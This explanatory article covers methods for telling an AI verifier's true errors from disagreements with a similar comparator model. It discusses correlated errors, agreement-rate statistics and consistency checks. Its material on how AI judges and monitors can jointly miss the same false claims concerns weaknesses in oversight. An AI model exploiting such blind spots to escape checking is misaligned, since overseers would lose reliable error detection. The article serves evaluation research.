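# How to show that an AI verifier's failures are errors and not disagreements between similar models

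## What it means for an AI verifier to fail

An AI verifier is an AI system that accepts or rejects something a person or another program has produced, such as a factual claim, an exam answer, a mathematical proof or a piece of code. Most verifiers are now large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text. A common way to estimate how many mistakes a verifier makes is to compare its verdicts with those of a second model. This comparison measures how often the two models disagree, not how often the verifier is wrong. The two rates can differ greatly when the models are similar, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

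### Everyday uses, and why another model supplies the comparison

One common task for an AI verifier is to check a written report against its sources. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 fact verifiers, models that read a document and a statement and decide whether the document supports it. Another common task is grading answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small open model from Meta graded answers to general-knowledge, science and medical questions. It received the question, the official answer and the answer under test, and replied yes or no. The researchers worried that a single judge might make systematic errors, so they had two models from other families grade some of the answers again.

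Software companies use verifiers to review code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in nearly every change the company's own engineers propose, though a human still approves the change. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote, as Kerner reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026). (A seller of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

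The obvious way to score any of these systems is to have competent people judge the same items, which is affordable when the items are simple. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents and a model's label about a tenth of a cent. Expert labels cost much more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected lawyers' assessments of AI-written work on just 30 legal tasks and valued the lawyers' time at roughly $48,500. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labels from cancer specialists at up to $500 an hour.

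*DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, used a model to judge 2,304 reports at about 27 cents each. The human check on that judge covered only 12 reports and required ten annotators with PhD-level training. Two of them labelled each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

A second model often supplies the labels in place of people, and its labels are sometimes called "ground truth". *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) scored models against another language model's labels on two collections of regulatory text, but it called those labels a proxy and based its main claims on other data. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's actions break a policy. Anthropic's model Sonnet 5 proposed the test labels, and a human reviewer checked each one and discarded the cases that failed. The researchers warned that this review does not make the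 labels independent of Sonnet 5. In one part of the test, a reviewer later judged a sample without seeing the labels and matched them on 76 of 78 cases. The paper reports this figure as agreement and does not use it to claim that the labels are accurate.

### Errors and disagreements

That caution rests on a distinction between two things a verdict can differ from. A *comparator* is whatever someone compares a verifier's verdicts with when nobody knows it to be right. It is often another model. A *reference standard* is the best available way of establishing the truth of a case, applied without using the verifier's verdict: running the program, say, or looking up the original record. An *error* is a verdict that differs from the truth of the case. A *disagreement* is a verdict that differs from the comparator's, whichever of the two is right. (Regulators of medical tests keep separate terms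 for the two comparisons.)

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* lets something wrong through, and a *false rejection* turns away something right. One overall score can hide the difference. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything scores 95% but catches none of the incorrect ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore separately computes the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. People also notice one kind of error more than the other. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is good evidence about false rejections, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer overlooked, because a missed bug produces no finding for an engineer to mark.

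A *shared error* is a case that two or more models get wrong in the same way. Ding writes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) that "agreement is not accuracy", since two models can reach the same answer through a common bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for whichever option comes first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that when one model checks another, nobody is warned of a shared error, because agreement looks the same whether both models are right or both are wrong.

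In an invented example, a verifier model and a comparator model each judge the same 100 claims as true or false, and they disagree on 8. Someone then establishes by other means whether each claim is true, and finds the following.

| | Comparator right | Comparator wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier right | 86 | 5 | 91 |
| Verifier wrong | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The verifier made 9 errors. A person who counts each disagreement as a failure would report 8 failures, but only 3 of those are errors. On the other 5 disputed claims, the verifier was right and the comparator wrong. That person would also miss the verifier's other 6 errors, which are among the 92 claims on which the models agreed.

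The mistake does more harm if somebody acts on the disagreement count. Suppose a developer adjusts the verifier until it matches the comparator on all 8 disputed claims. The verifier gains 3 correct verdicts and loses 5, so its errors rise from 9 to 11 even though disagreements fall from 8 to 0.

The 6 shared errors are also more than chance would produce. If the models erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 9% of 11% of the claims, or roughly one claim in a hundred. This calculation assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth of a case is fixed, one model's error makes the other's no more or less likely. (Strictly, one should multiply separately for the true claims and the false ones, because a model may err more often on one group.) The condition "once the truth is fixed" matters because two good models will agree most of the time simply by both being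 right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that are each correct on a random 90% of cases and so are both right on 81% by chance alone. *Error correlation* is how much more, or less, often two models err on the same cases than independent errors would. It can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were all wrong on 51 items where independence predicted fewer than one.

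### What similar models have in common

Training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared mistakes. The major developers all draw on the public internet, so a falsehood that many websites repeat can end up in every model. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests this as one explanation for why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar forecasting mistakes. He also suggests that all three developers tune their models on human ratings of answers, which may push the models toward the same habits, and that all three use the same broad type of neural network. He could not separate these causes with his data.

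Models can also learn directly from one another's output. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one model wrote training data for a second, the "student", and a judge model then rated the student's work. Judges favoured students trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The paper's bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from the same family but a different series had.

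Two products from different companies may share a base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular uses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a judge that Perplexity sells under its own name but built from Qwen3.8-27B, another developer's open model. A team that used this judge to check a Qwen model might wrongly think the judge was independent. Some relationships between models are not public. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question both missed, and knew of no stated connection between the two.

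Kim and colleagues also compared hundreds of models and found that pairs shared more mistakes when they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for these features, so switching to another developer's model offers less protection than one might hope.

The remaining sources of similarity come from how people use the models. A misleading example in a prompt can mislead every model that receives it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested two models, giving each the same five worked examples before every question in a test run. One model began copying the examples' answer letters, and its answers to unrelated questions then became correlated. When he drew each answer separately, he detected no such correlation.

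Shared context can have a similar effect. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that a model reviewing its own work in the same conversation has the same training data, parameters and preceding discussion as when it wrote the work. A fresh conversation removes only the preceding discussion. A different model has different parameters, but Song says this doesn't guarantee different training data or independent errors. Even unrelated models may repeat the same error if they search the web and read the same mistaken page.

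Even so, two models can fail in different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as verifiers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. OpenAI's model, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. Showing that two verifiers fail alike therefore requires measuring their errors on the task at hand, because shared features are only a reason to suspect that they do.

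### Hard cases and unsettled questions

An overlap in errors does not prove that two models are similar, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are hard, and that two unrelated models each get a random half of the hard claims wrong and every easy claim right. Each model has an error rate of 5%. If their errors were independent across all 100 claims, both models would be wrong on the same claim 0.25 times on average. Here the average is 2.5, ten times as many, because all their errors fall among the same 10 hard claims.

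On multiple-choice questions, which wrong answers models choose can help explain why they failed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On some, the models' answers were spread across the nine wrong options about as widely as random guesses would be, which suggests the questions were simply hard. On others, every model chose the same wrong option, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone. A verifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide this evidence, because each item has only one possible wrong verdict.

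The answer key may also be wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up, and found that the models missed the same questions in the same direction. The researchers list three causes that would look the same in their data: knowledge from similar texts, some feature of the questions, and wrong answers in the key. They tested the third with an audit, which marked 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers. Removing those questions barely changed the pattern. The study does not separate the other two causes.

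Some questions have no settled answer, so neither of two conflicting verdicts is an error. Seo and colleagues found that these are common. They ran four models on 1,749 test items and kept the 344 cases in which a model contradicted the human label but three other model judges found no error in the model's reasoning. Two people then examined each case. They found that the item was ambiguous in 159 cases, the human label was wrong in 117, and the model was wrong in only 68. Counting all 344 mismatches as model failures would therefore have been wrong about four times out of five. The share of model errors among all mismatches was probably higher, because the filter favoured cases that the model had argued well.

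Most of the ambiguities were mundane. For example, a document gave a surname where the statement gave a full name, or 1000.3 where the statement gave 1000. In one item, the ambiguity was whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football club.

Judges can also differ because they are answering different questions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a model judge that was meant to flag false statements by AI agents working in a team. The judge had flagged agents that only reported a teammate's mistake as well as agents that asserted the mistake themselves. Three new judges, which had separate labels for asserting and reporting, disagreed with the old one about these reports. The old judge had also flagged some items that a majority of the new judges labelled correct or absent. Whether its verdicts on the reports were errors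 depends on what the flag was supposed to mean, and somebody has to decide that before scoring anything. Cases that remain unclear after that decision should be counted separately from errors.

### Three kinds of evidence that can identify an error

An *independent reference check* establishes the truth of a case without relying on either model, so it can show which of two disagreeing models is wrong and whether two agreeing models are both wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses a limited form of this check. When a panel of model judges seems likely to miss the same false claims, the system sends the claims the panel accepted to be checked against sources. *Held-out ground truth* consists of answers that neither the verifier nor its comparators could have seen or influenced, so a good score cannot come from memorising the answers or helping to write them. *Adversarial test cases* are chosen or built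 to make a verifier fail, and each has an answer established independently of any model's verdict. They can expose errors too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

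## What agreement rates can prove without an answer key

All of this evidence takes money or effort to gather, because somebody has to establish what is true. Without that step, a developer can collect thousands of verdicts from several models in a day. Statisticians have studied since the 1970s how much judges' verdicts reveal about the judges' accuracy. Verdicts alone can prove that some errors exist, but estimating accuracy from them requires an assumption about how often the judges fail together.

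### One equation with three unknowns

Suppose a verifier and a comparator each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same claims. Let p₁ be the verifier's error rate, p₂ the comparator's error rate and b the rate of shared error. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong models must give the same one, so the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The verifier is wrong alone on a share p₁ − b of the claims, and the comparator is wrong alone on a share p₂ − b. Adding the two gives

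disagreement rate = p₁ + p₂ − 2b.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) gives the same identity for the agreement rate, which is 1 minus the disagreement rate. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the disagreement rate is 9% + 11% − 2 × 6% = 8%.

Without an answer key, only the 8% is observable, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce it.

| Verifier's error rate | Comparator's error rate | Shared error | Disagreement |
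|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| 9% | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 8% |
| 100% | 92% | 92% | 8% |

Collecting more claims would make the 8% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct. The two error rates must add up to at least 8% and can't differ by more than 8 points. Either rate could still be as high as 100%, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout an answer key doesn't change any of the disagreements.

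A verifier's agreement rate equals its accuracy only if it shares exactly half of the comparator's errors, because by the identity, accuracy minus agreement equals p₂ − 2b. Even so, people sometimes report agreement as accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example in which two models each get two of four items right and agree on two, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%, although the comparator does no better than chance. If the verifier shares more than half of the comparator's errors, agreement overstates accuracy. When both models err on 30% of claims and share most of those errors, as in the table, agreement is 92% and accuracy is 70%.

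### What a disagreement does prove

If two models give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one model is wrong. An 8% disagreement rate on yes-or-no questions therefore proves that the two error rates average at least 4%, though it doesn't show how the errors divide between the models. The argument extends to larger panels. On any one claim, the panel does best if its most popular verdict is the right one, and in that case every dissenting verdict is wrong. (Similar bounds apply when one model gives contradictory answers to related questions.)

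Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* applied this argument to fact-checking in July 2026. Lenz gave 1,000 recent claims from users of its fact-checking platform to five leading models that could search the web, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI. Each model had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, and 997 claims received a usable verdict from all five. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a single general-purpose model is not enough.

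| Verdicts on a claim | Claims | Fewest wrong verdicts per claim |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 365 | 0 |
| One model dissents | 246 | 1 |
| Two models dissent from a majority | 274 | 2 |
| No majority | 112 | 3 |

At least one model was therefore wrong on 63% of the claims, at least two on 39% and at least three on 11%. In total, the models gave at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, an average error rate of at least 23%.

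The bound assumes that only one of the five labels is right for each claim. Lenz Research concedes that some claims may reasonably fit more than one. On 400 of the 632 disputed claims, the verdicts were at most one step apart, as with True and Mostly True. If any verdict within one step of the best label counted as correct, two verdicts would have to be at least three steps apart to prove an error. That happened on 109 claims, or 11% of all claims.

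The count can't show which model was wrong either. Perplexity's model matched the majority of the other four only 63% of the time, against 86% for Anthropic's. It also used the three middle labels for 56% of claims, compared with 16% for Google's. Perplexity's model may be the worst judge of the five or the most careful one. The 365 unanimous claims add nothing to the bound, although all five models may be wrong on some of them. Verdicts two or more steps apart fell to 3% of claims where every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, but models that share a false belief can all be confident in it.

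### How three independent judges reveal their accuracies

Agreement rates can show much more than a lower bound if we also assume that the judges' errors are conditionally independent given the true answer. The truth is then the only thing that makes judges agree more than chance would, so a judge who agrees more with the others must be more accurate. With three judges, we can use their agreement rates to estimate how accurate each one is.

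Let u = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that u is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree at a rate of a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which simplifies to (1 + u₁u₂)/2.

For example, three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have u values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their pairs agree at rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. Someone who sees only these rates can double each one and subtract 1 to get u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32 and u₂u₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the two products that contain u₁ and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If the judges are assumed to be better than chance, u₁ is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps recover the other two accuracies. The assumption is needed because u₁ could also be −0.8, since judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3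 would agree at the same rates.

Platanios and colleagues published a version of this formula. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) showed that it can fail even when errors are conditionally independent, because a judge may err more often on false claims than on true ones. Suppose half of the claims are true, and three lenient judges each reject 2% of the true claims and accept 38% of the false ones. Each judge's accuracy is 80%. All three make most of their errors on the false claims, so pairs agree on about 74.5% of claims and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

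Corrada-Emmanuel's correction is to count how often each of the eight possible combinations of three judges' votes occurs, instead of only how often pairs agree. There are seven unknowns: the share of claims that are true, and each judge's accuracy on the true claims and on the false ones. The eight frequencies must add up to 1, so they supply seven equations. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) recovers the same quantities from covariances, which measure how much judges' verdicts vary together. This method works for three or more conditionally independent judges if most are better than chance.

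*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) explains that two judges are generally too few to estimate error rates without an answer key. A classical workaround is to divide the claims into two groups with different shares of true claims, and to assume that each judge has the same error rates in both. For an AI fact-checker, the groups might be claims from encyclopaedias and claims from rumour sites. Each group supplies three frequencies (how often one judge accepts, how often the other does, and how often both do). That gives six equations for six unknowns, which are the two error rates of each judge and the share of true claims in each group. The method fails if the rumours are also harder to judge, because the error rates then differ between the groups.

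### Three models that fail together

Suppose that three models all fail on the same 20% of cases and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Each model is right on 90% of the remaining 80% of cases, so its true accuracy is 72%. Any two models agree on all of the shared failures and on 82% of the other cases, which gives an agreement rate of 85.6%. From that rate, the three-judge formula gives u² = 0.712 and an estimated accuracy of about 92%. It therefore puts the error rate at about 8%, when the true rate is 28%.

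A larger sample would not reveal the mistake, because three models that really were 92.2% accurate and made independent errors would produce the same agreement rates.

| | Shared failures | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 92.2% |
| Each pair agrees | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| All three agree | 78.4% | 78.4% |

If half the cases are true and the errors are split evenly between true and false cases, each of the eight voting patterns also occurs as often in one situation as in the other, so nobody could tell the two situations apart from the votes.

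Scoring each model against the majority verdict does no better. Each model here would match the majority on 92.8% of cases. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) notes that majority scoring always returns plausible numbers, so its results never show when its assumptions have failed.

The 20% is invented, but real models can also share far more errors than independence predicts, as the panel of nine model judges did.

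### Assumptions in place of labels

Adding judges does not supply the missing information. Platanios and colleagues count one unknown error rate for each judge and each group of judges that could err together, which makes 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns for N judges. They count one equation for the agreement rate of each group of two or more, which makes 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations. Five judges give 31 unknowns and 26 equations. Corrada-Emmanuel objects that counting these equations is misleading because they are not independent. With three judges, for example, the pairwise agreement rates already determine how often all three agree, so the shortage of equations is worse than the count suggests.

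Platanios and colleagues assume that errors are as independent as the observed agreement allows, so of the infinitely many solutions, their method picks the one whose joint error rates are closest to what independence would predict. On two real data sets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. One data set came from NELL, a system that learns to categorise noun phrases using classifiers that rely on different kinds of evidence. One classifier used spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" may be a city, and another used nearby words such as "mayor of". Classifiers like these should be less likely to fail together than language models trained on the same web pages. For the three models that share 20% of their failures, the method would estimate an accuracy of 92%, because independent errors fit their agreement rates perfectly.

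An older and still common approach comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 studied doctors assessing the same patients' files. Their procedure starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict. It scores each judge against that guess, gives more weight to the judges who score well, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe and colleagues point out that it may settle on a local optimum rather than the best solution. Because it has no labels, the procedure assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true answer, and that a judge is equally likely to err on every case with the same true answer. Hard cases violate both assumptions because they raise every judge's chance of error at once.

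*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) allows some judges to depend on one another. It assumes that judges fall into groups, that each group draws on one hidden source of information, and that the sources are independent given the truth. The groups can then be inferred from the verdicts. If four judges are all independent given the truth, the covariances of their verdicts satisfy cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(3,2). Two judges whose covariance repeatedly breaks such equalities probably share a source.

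The researchers tested this on a competition to find cancer-related mutations, where one data set had verdicts from 124 programs. In the data set with the largest gain, their method had an error rate of 1.8% (averaged over the two kinds of error), against 2.3% for a method that assumed independence and 4.3% for majority voting. But the approach needs several separate sources. If every judge draws on one source, the verdicts can't be used to tell that source from the truth. The researchers also note that their model is in general not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can produce the same data.

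*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for panels of language-model judges. It treats each score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and "confounders", features such as length or style that sway many judges at once. The method separates the variation that judges share into several factors and, by default, takes the strongest to be quality. This default replaces labels with the assumption that judges respond more to quality than to any shared bias. Where this is doubtful, the paper suggests using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor, or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly.

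Tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small models as judges on 12 human-rated datasets. On all six datasets that asked for numerical scores, CARE came closer to the human ratings than the alternatives, with up to 26.8% less error than majority voting. On five of the six that asked for a category or a preference, one of its two versions was the most accurate. The results varied a good deal between versions. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 54% of the time and the other 70%, while majority voting scored 63%. The Dawid-Skene method did well on some datasets but scored 55% on another where majority voting scored 70%.

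CARE also reduced some failures that the judges shared. When an answer consisted only of the word "Solution", the majority accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%. These gains are good evidence for the method on these tasks, but measuring them required human labels. On a new task without labels, a user cannot confirm that quality is the strongest factor, because a bias that affected all the judges more than quality did would be mistaken for quality.

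### Looking for warnings in the algebra

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) uses the verdicts to test the independence assumption itself. The share of true claims in any finite set is a fraction, such as 400 out of 1,000. If three judges' errors are exactly independent within the set, the formula based on the eight voting patterns also returns a fraction. If it returns an irrational or imaginary number, the errors were not independent. The test assumes little more than that each case has one right answer, but it provides only a warning. A user who trusts the estimate when no warning appears is assuming that dependent judges would have triggered one.

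The strict test gives a warning for almost any real data, because even unrelated judges will share slightly more or fewer errors than expected in a given sample. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept that this limits its practical use. Responding only to severe signs, such as imaginary numbers, is not dependable either. Corrada-Emmanuel ran the formula on sets of 1,000 items whose answers he knew. On one set of census records, correlated classifiers produced an imaginary result. On another set from the same source, the formula returned ordinary-looking numbers but put one classifier's accuracy on one class at about 80%, when it was 55.5%. On artificial data, the result contained an irrational square root, although the estimated accuracies were within five percentage points of the truth.

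For the three models that share 20% of their failures, the estimate contains the square root of 0.712, which is irrational, so the estimate would fail the strict test. But a user who had learned to ignore small irregularities would see a plausible estimate of 92.2%.

With four judges, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also propose applying the formula to each of the four possible trios, and they conjecture that consistent answers imply uncorrelated errors. Equally similar models would pass this check despite their correlated errors. If a fourth model fails on the same 20% of cases, all four trios return 92%. In his later work on streaming algorithms, Corrada-Emmanuel used several such checks to discard trios that looked too correlated. The remaining trios sometimes gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, but he reports that even small correlations remain a challenge. The checks can establish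 that an evaluation is consistent with the votes, but he writes that establishing that it is true "cannot be achieved without the answer key".

### Different models, equally good fit

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test and have no certain way of diagnosing the disease. They often use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate the accuracies that best explain the results of several tests. The Dawid-Skene method is an early example. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three conditionally independent tests and concludes that these formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests are not conditionally independent.

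Later models let tests depend on one another, but researchers have to choose the form of the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice biases the estimated accuracies and that, with few tests, the usual measures of fit may not distinguish the competing models. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard*, met this problem in 2016 with tests for infection with the bacterium *Campylobacter*. They warn that different assumptions about dependence can give inconsistent accuracies, and that researchers rarely check their models thoroughly.

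The accuracy estimates of 72% and 92% for the same three AI models are an extreme case, since both explanations fit the votes perfectly. Adding a fourth model of the same kind could in principle distinguish the explanations. The four models would split two against two on 3.9% of cases if they shared failures, and on 3.1% if their errors were independent. A sample of a few hundred cases would usually be too small to detect this difference. Detecting it would show that the errors are dependent, but estimating accuracy would still require assuming a particular form of dependence.

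*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing that choice on knowledge of how the tests work. Two blood tests that measure the same substance, for example, may well fail on the same patients. Users of commercial AI models seldom know this much about them, because developers don't always disclose what their models have in common. Establishing the correct answers for some cases is more dependable. According to an NIH summary of Albert and Dodd's later work, doing this for even a small percentage of cases made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

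## Finding shared errors through contradictions

A contradiction can prove that a verifier is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, exactly one of the claims "17 × 24 is less than 400" and "17 × 24 is at least 400" is true, which makes them a *complement pair*. A verifier that accepts both has made a false acceptance, and one that rejects both has made a false rejection, though we can't tell which verdict is wrong without doing the arithmetic.

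If two verifiers both accept two claims that contradict each other, they share an error. Their agreement on a single claim cannot prove this, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own logical checks. Asking the verifiers about the second claim provides evidence that adding more models to judge the first would not.

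### Contradictions within one model

Since the 1990s, software testers have run programs on related inputs whose correct outputs must have a known relationship, so that any violation reveals a bug. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this idea to AI models in areas where people can't easily judge individual answers.

One of their tests used chess. If a board has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who is winning. The researchers gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, and compared its evaluations of the original and transformed boards, which ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On about 180 positions, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

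In another test, language models estimated the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of the 175 pairs of questions, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean a model has no bugs.

Newer models rarely fail on a simple negation. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4 answered both a logic question and its negation correctly 98.6% of the time. Harder rewordings, such as double negatives, caused more trouble, and the model got all five versions right for only 86.6% of the questions. (The answers had to match a key, so these figures include ordinary mistakes as well as contradictions.)

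Verifiers often contradict themselves when they apply long lists of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested six judge models on whether AI conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. Across the six judges, the verdict on the whole list conflicted with the verdicts on separate rules in roughly 40% to 80% of the 500 scenarios.

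These conflicts are weaker evidence of error than the chess results, because a contradiction proves an error only if the two answers can't both be right. A rotated chess position has the same value as the original, but a rule may reasonably mean something different when other rules surround it. Liao and colleagues note that lawyers read statutes this way.

### How much error two models can share

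Gorbett and colleagues extended the check from one model to two. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from a passage and the sentiment of film reviews.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The *text output* was the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to predict whether a claim is true. A probe might detect knowledge that the model's answer doesn't express, but it needs training on claims with known answers. The study used mass-mean probes, which compare a claim's activations with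 the averages for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which use logistic regression to find the best dividing line between the two groups.

The study's main measure is *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept. (It leaves out true claims that both models reject.) Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Then

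false agreement = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of f₁ and f₂, because two models can't share more false acceptances than either one makes.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 would raise this to about 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%, ten times the independent rate. The individual error rates therefore don't determine how often the models share an error, and measuring even those rates requires an answer key.

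### A lower bound without an answer key

Complement pairs give a minimum for false agreement without any labels. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Anyone can count these 6 pairs without knowing which claim is true, so false agreement must be at least 6%.

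In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The researchers call this a *shared flip*. Each model's two answers are consistent, and the verdicts look exactly like those of two correct models.

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | The models share a false acceptance |
| Both claims | One claim | The first model made a false acceptance; the second may have made the same one |
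| One claim | The same claim | Nothing |
| One claim | The other claim | One model is wrong about both claims |

The same verdicts can't give a higher minimum unless we assume something about which claims are true. When both models accept the same claim in a pair and not the other, swapping the true and false labels leaves every verdict unchanged, as it did for votes on single claims. Without labels, the only maximum we can calculate is the share of pairs in which both models accept a common claim, and it is too high to be useful. For text outputs, the median of this maximum ranged from 71% to 94% across the datasets, while actual false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

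The minimum also depends on careful wording. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays" could both be true at different times of year, so a verifier could accept both without making a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from negations and labels already in the datasets, but anyone checking new claims would have to write the complements, probably with a model's help. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated related questions with a model and used another model call to reject badly formed sets. That approach takes little human effort, but mistakes by the model that writes or filters the pairs can look like mistakes by the verifier.

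### What the double acceptances revealed

Someone who relies on two verifiers mainly wants to know how many of the claims that both verifiers accept are false. Suppose the models accept a common claim in 80 pairs of the 100-pair example. That claim is false in 10 of the 80, or 12.5%. The 6 double acceptances alone prove the figure is at least 7.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues made this calculation for the models' text outputs. On the three harder datasets with complement pairs, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false. Double acceptances were enough to prove, without labels, that at least 2% to 11% was false. These figures are medians over pairs of models, so some pairs did worse. On the short factual statements, less than 3% was false. The models had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, so verifiers that reason first may share fewer errors.

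Before calculating these figures, the researchers corrected for the models accepting far too many claims. At their ordinary settings, the models accepted both claims in many pairs, and these double acceptances accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement. Raising the threshold for acceptance until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did reduced that share to between 30% and 78%. The check therefore works best on verifiers that accept almost anything, which are also the easiest to catch by other means.

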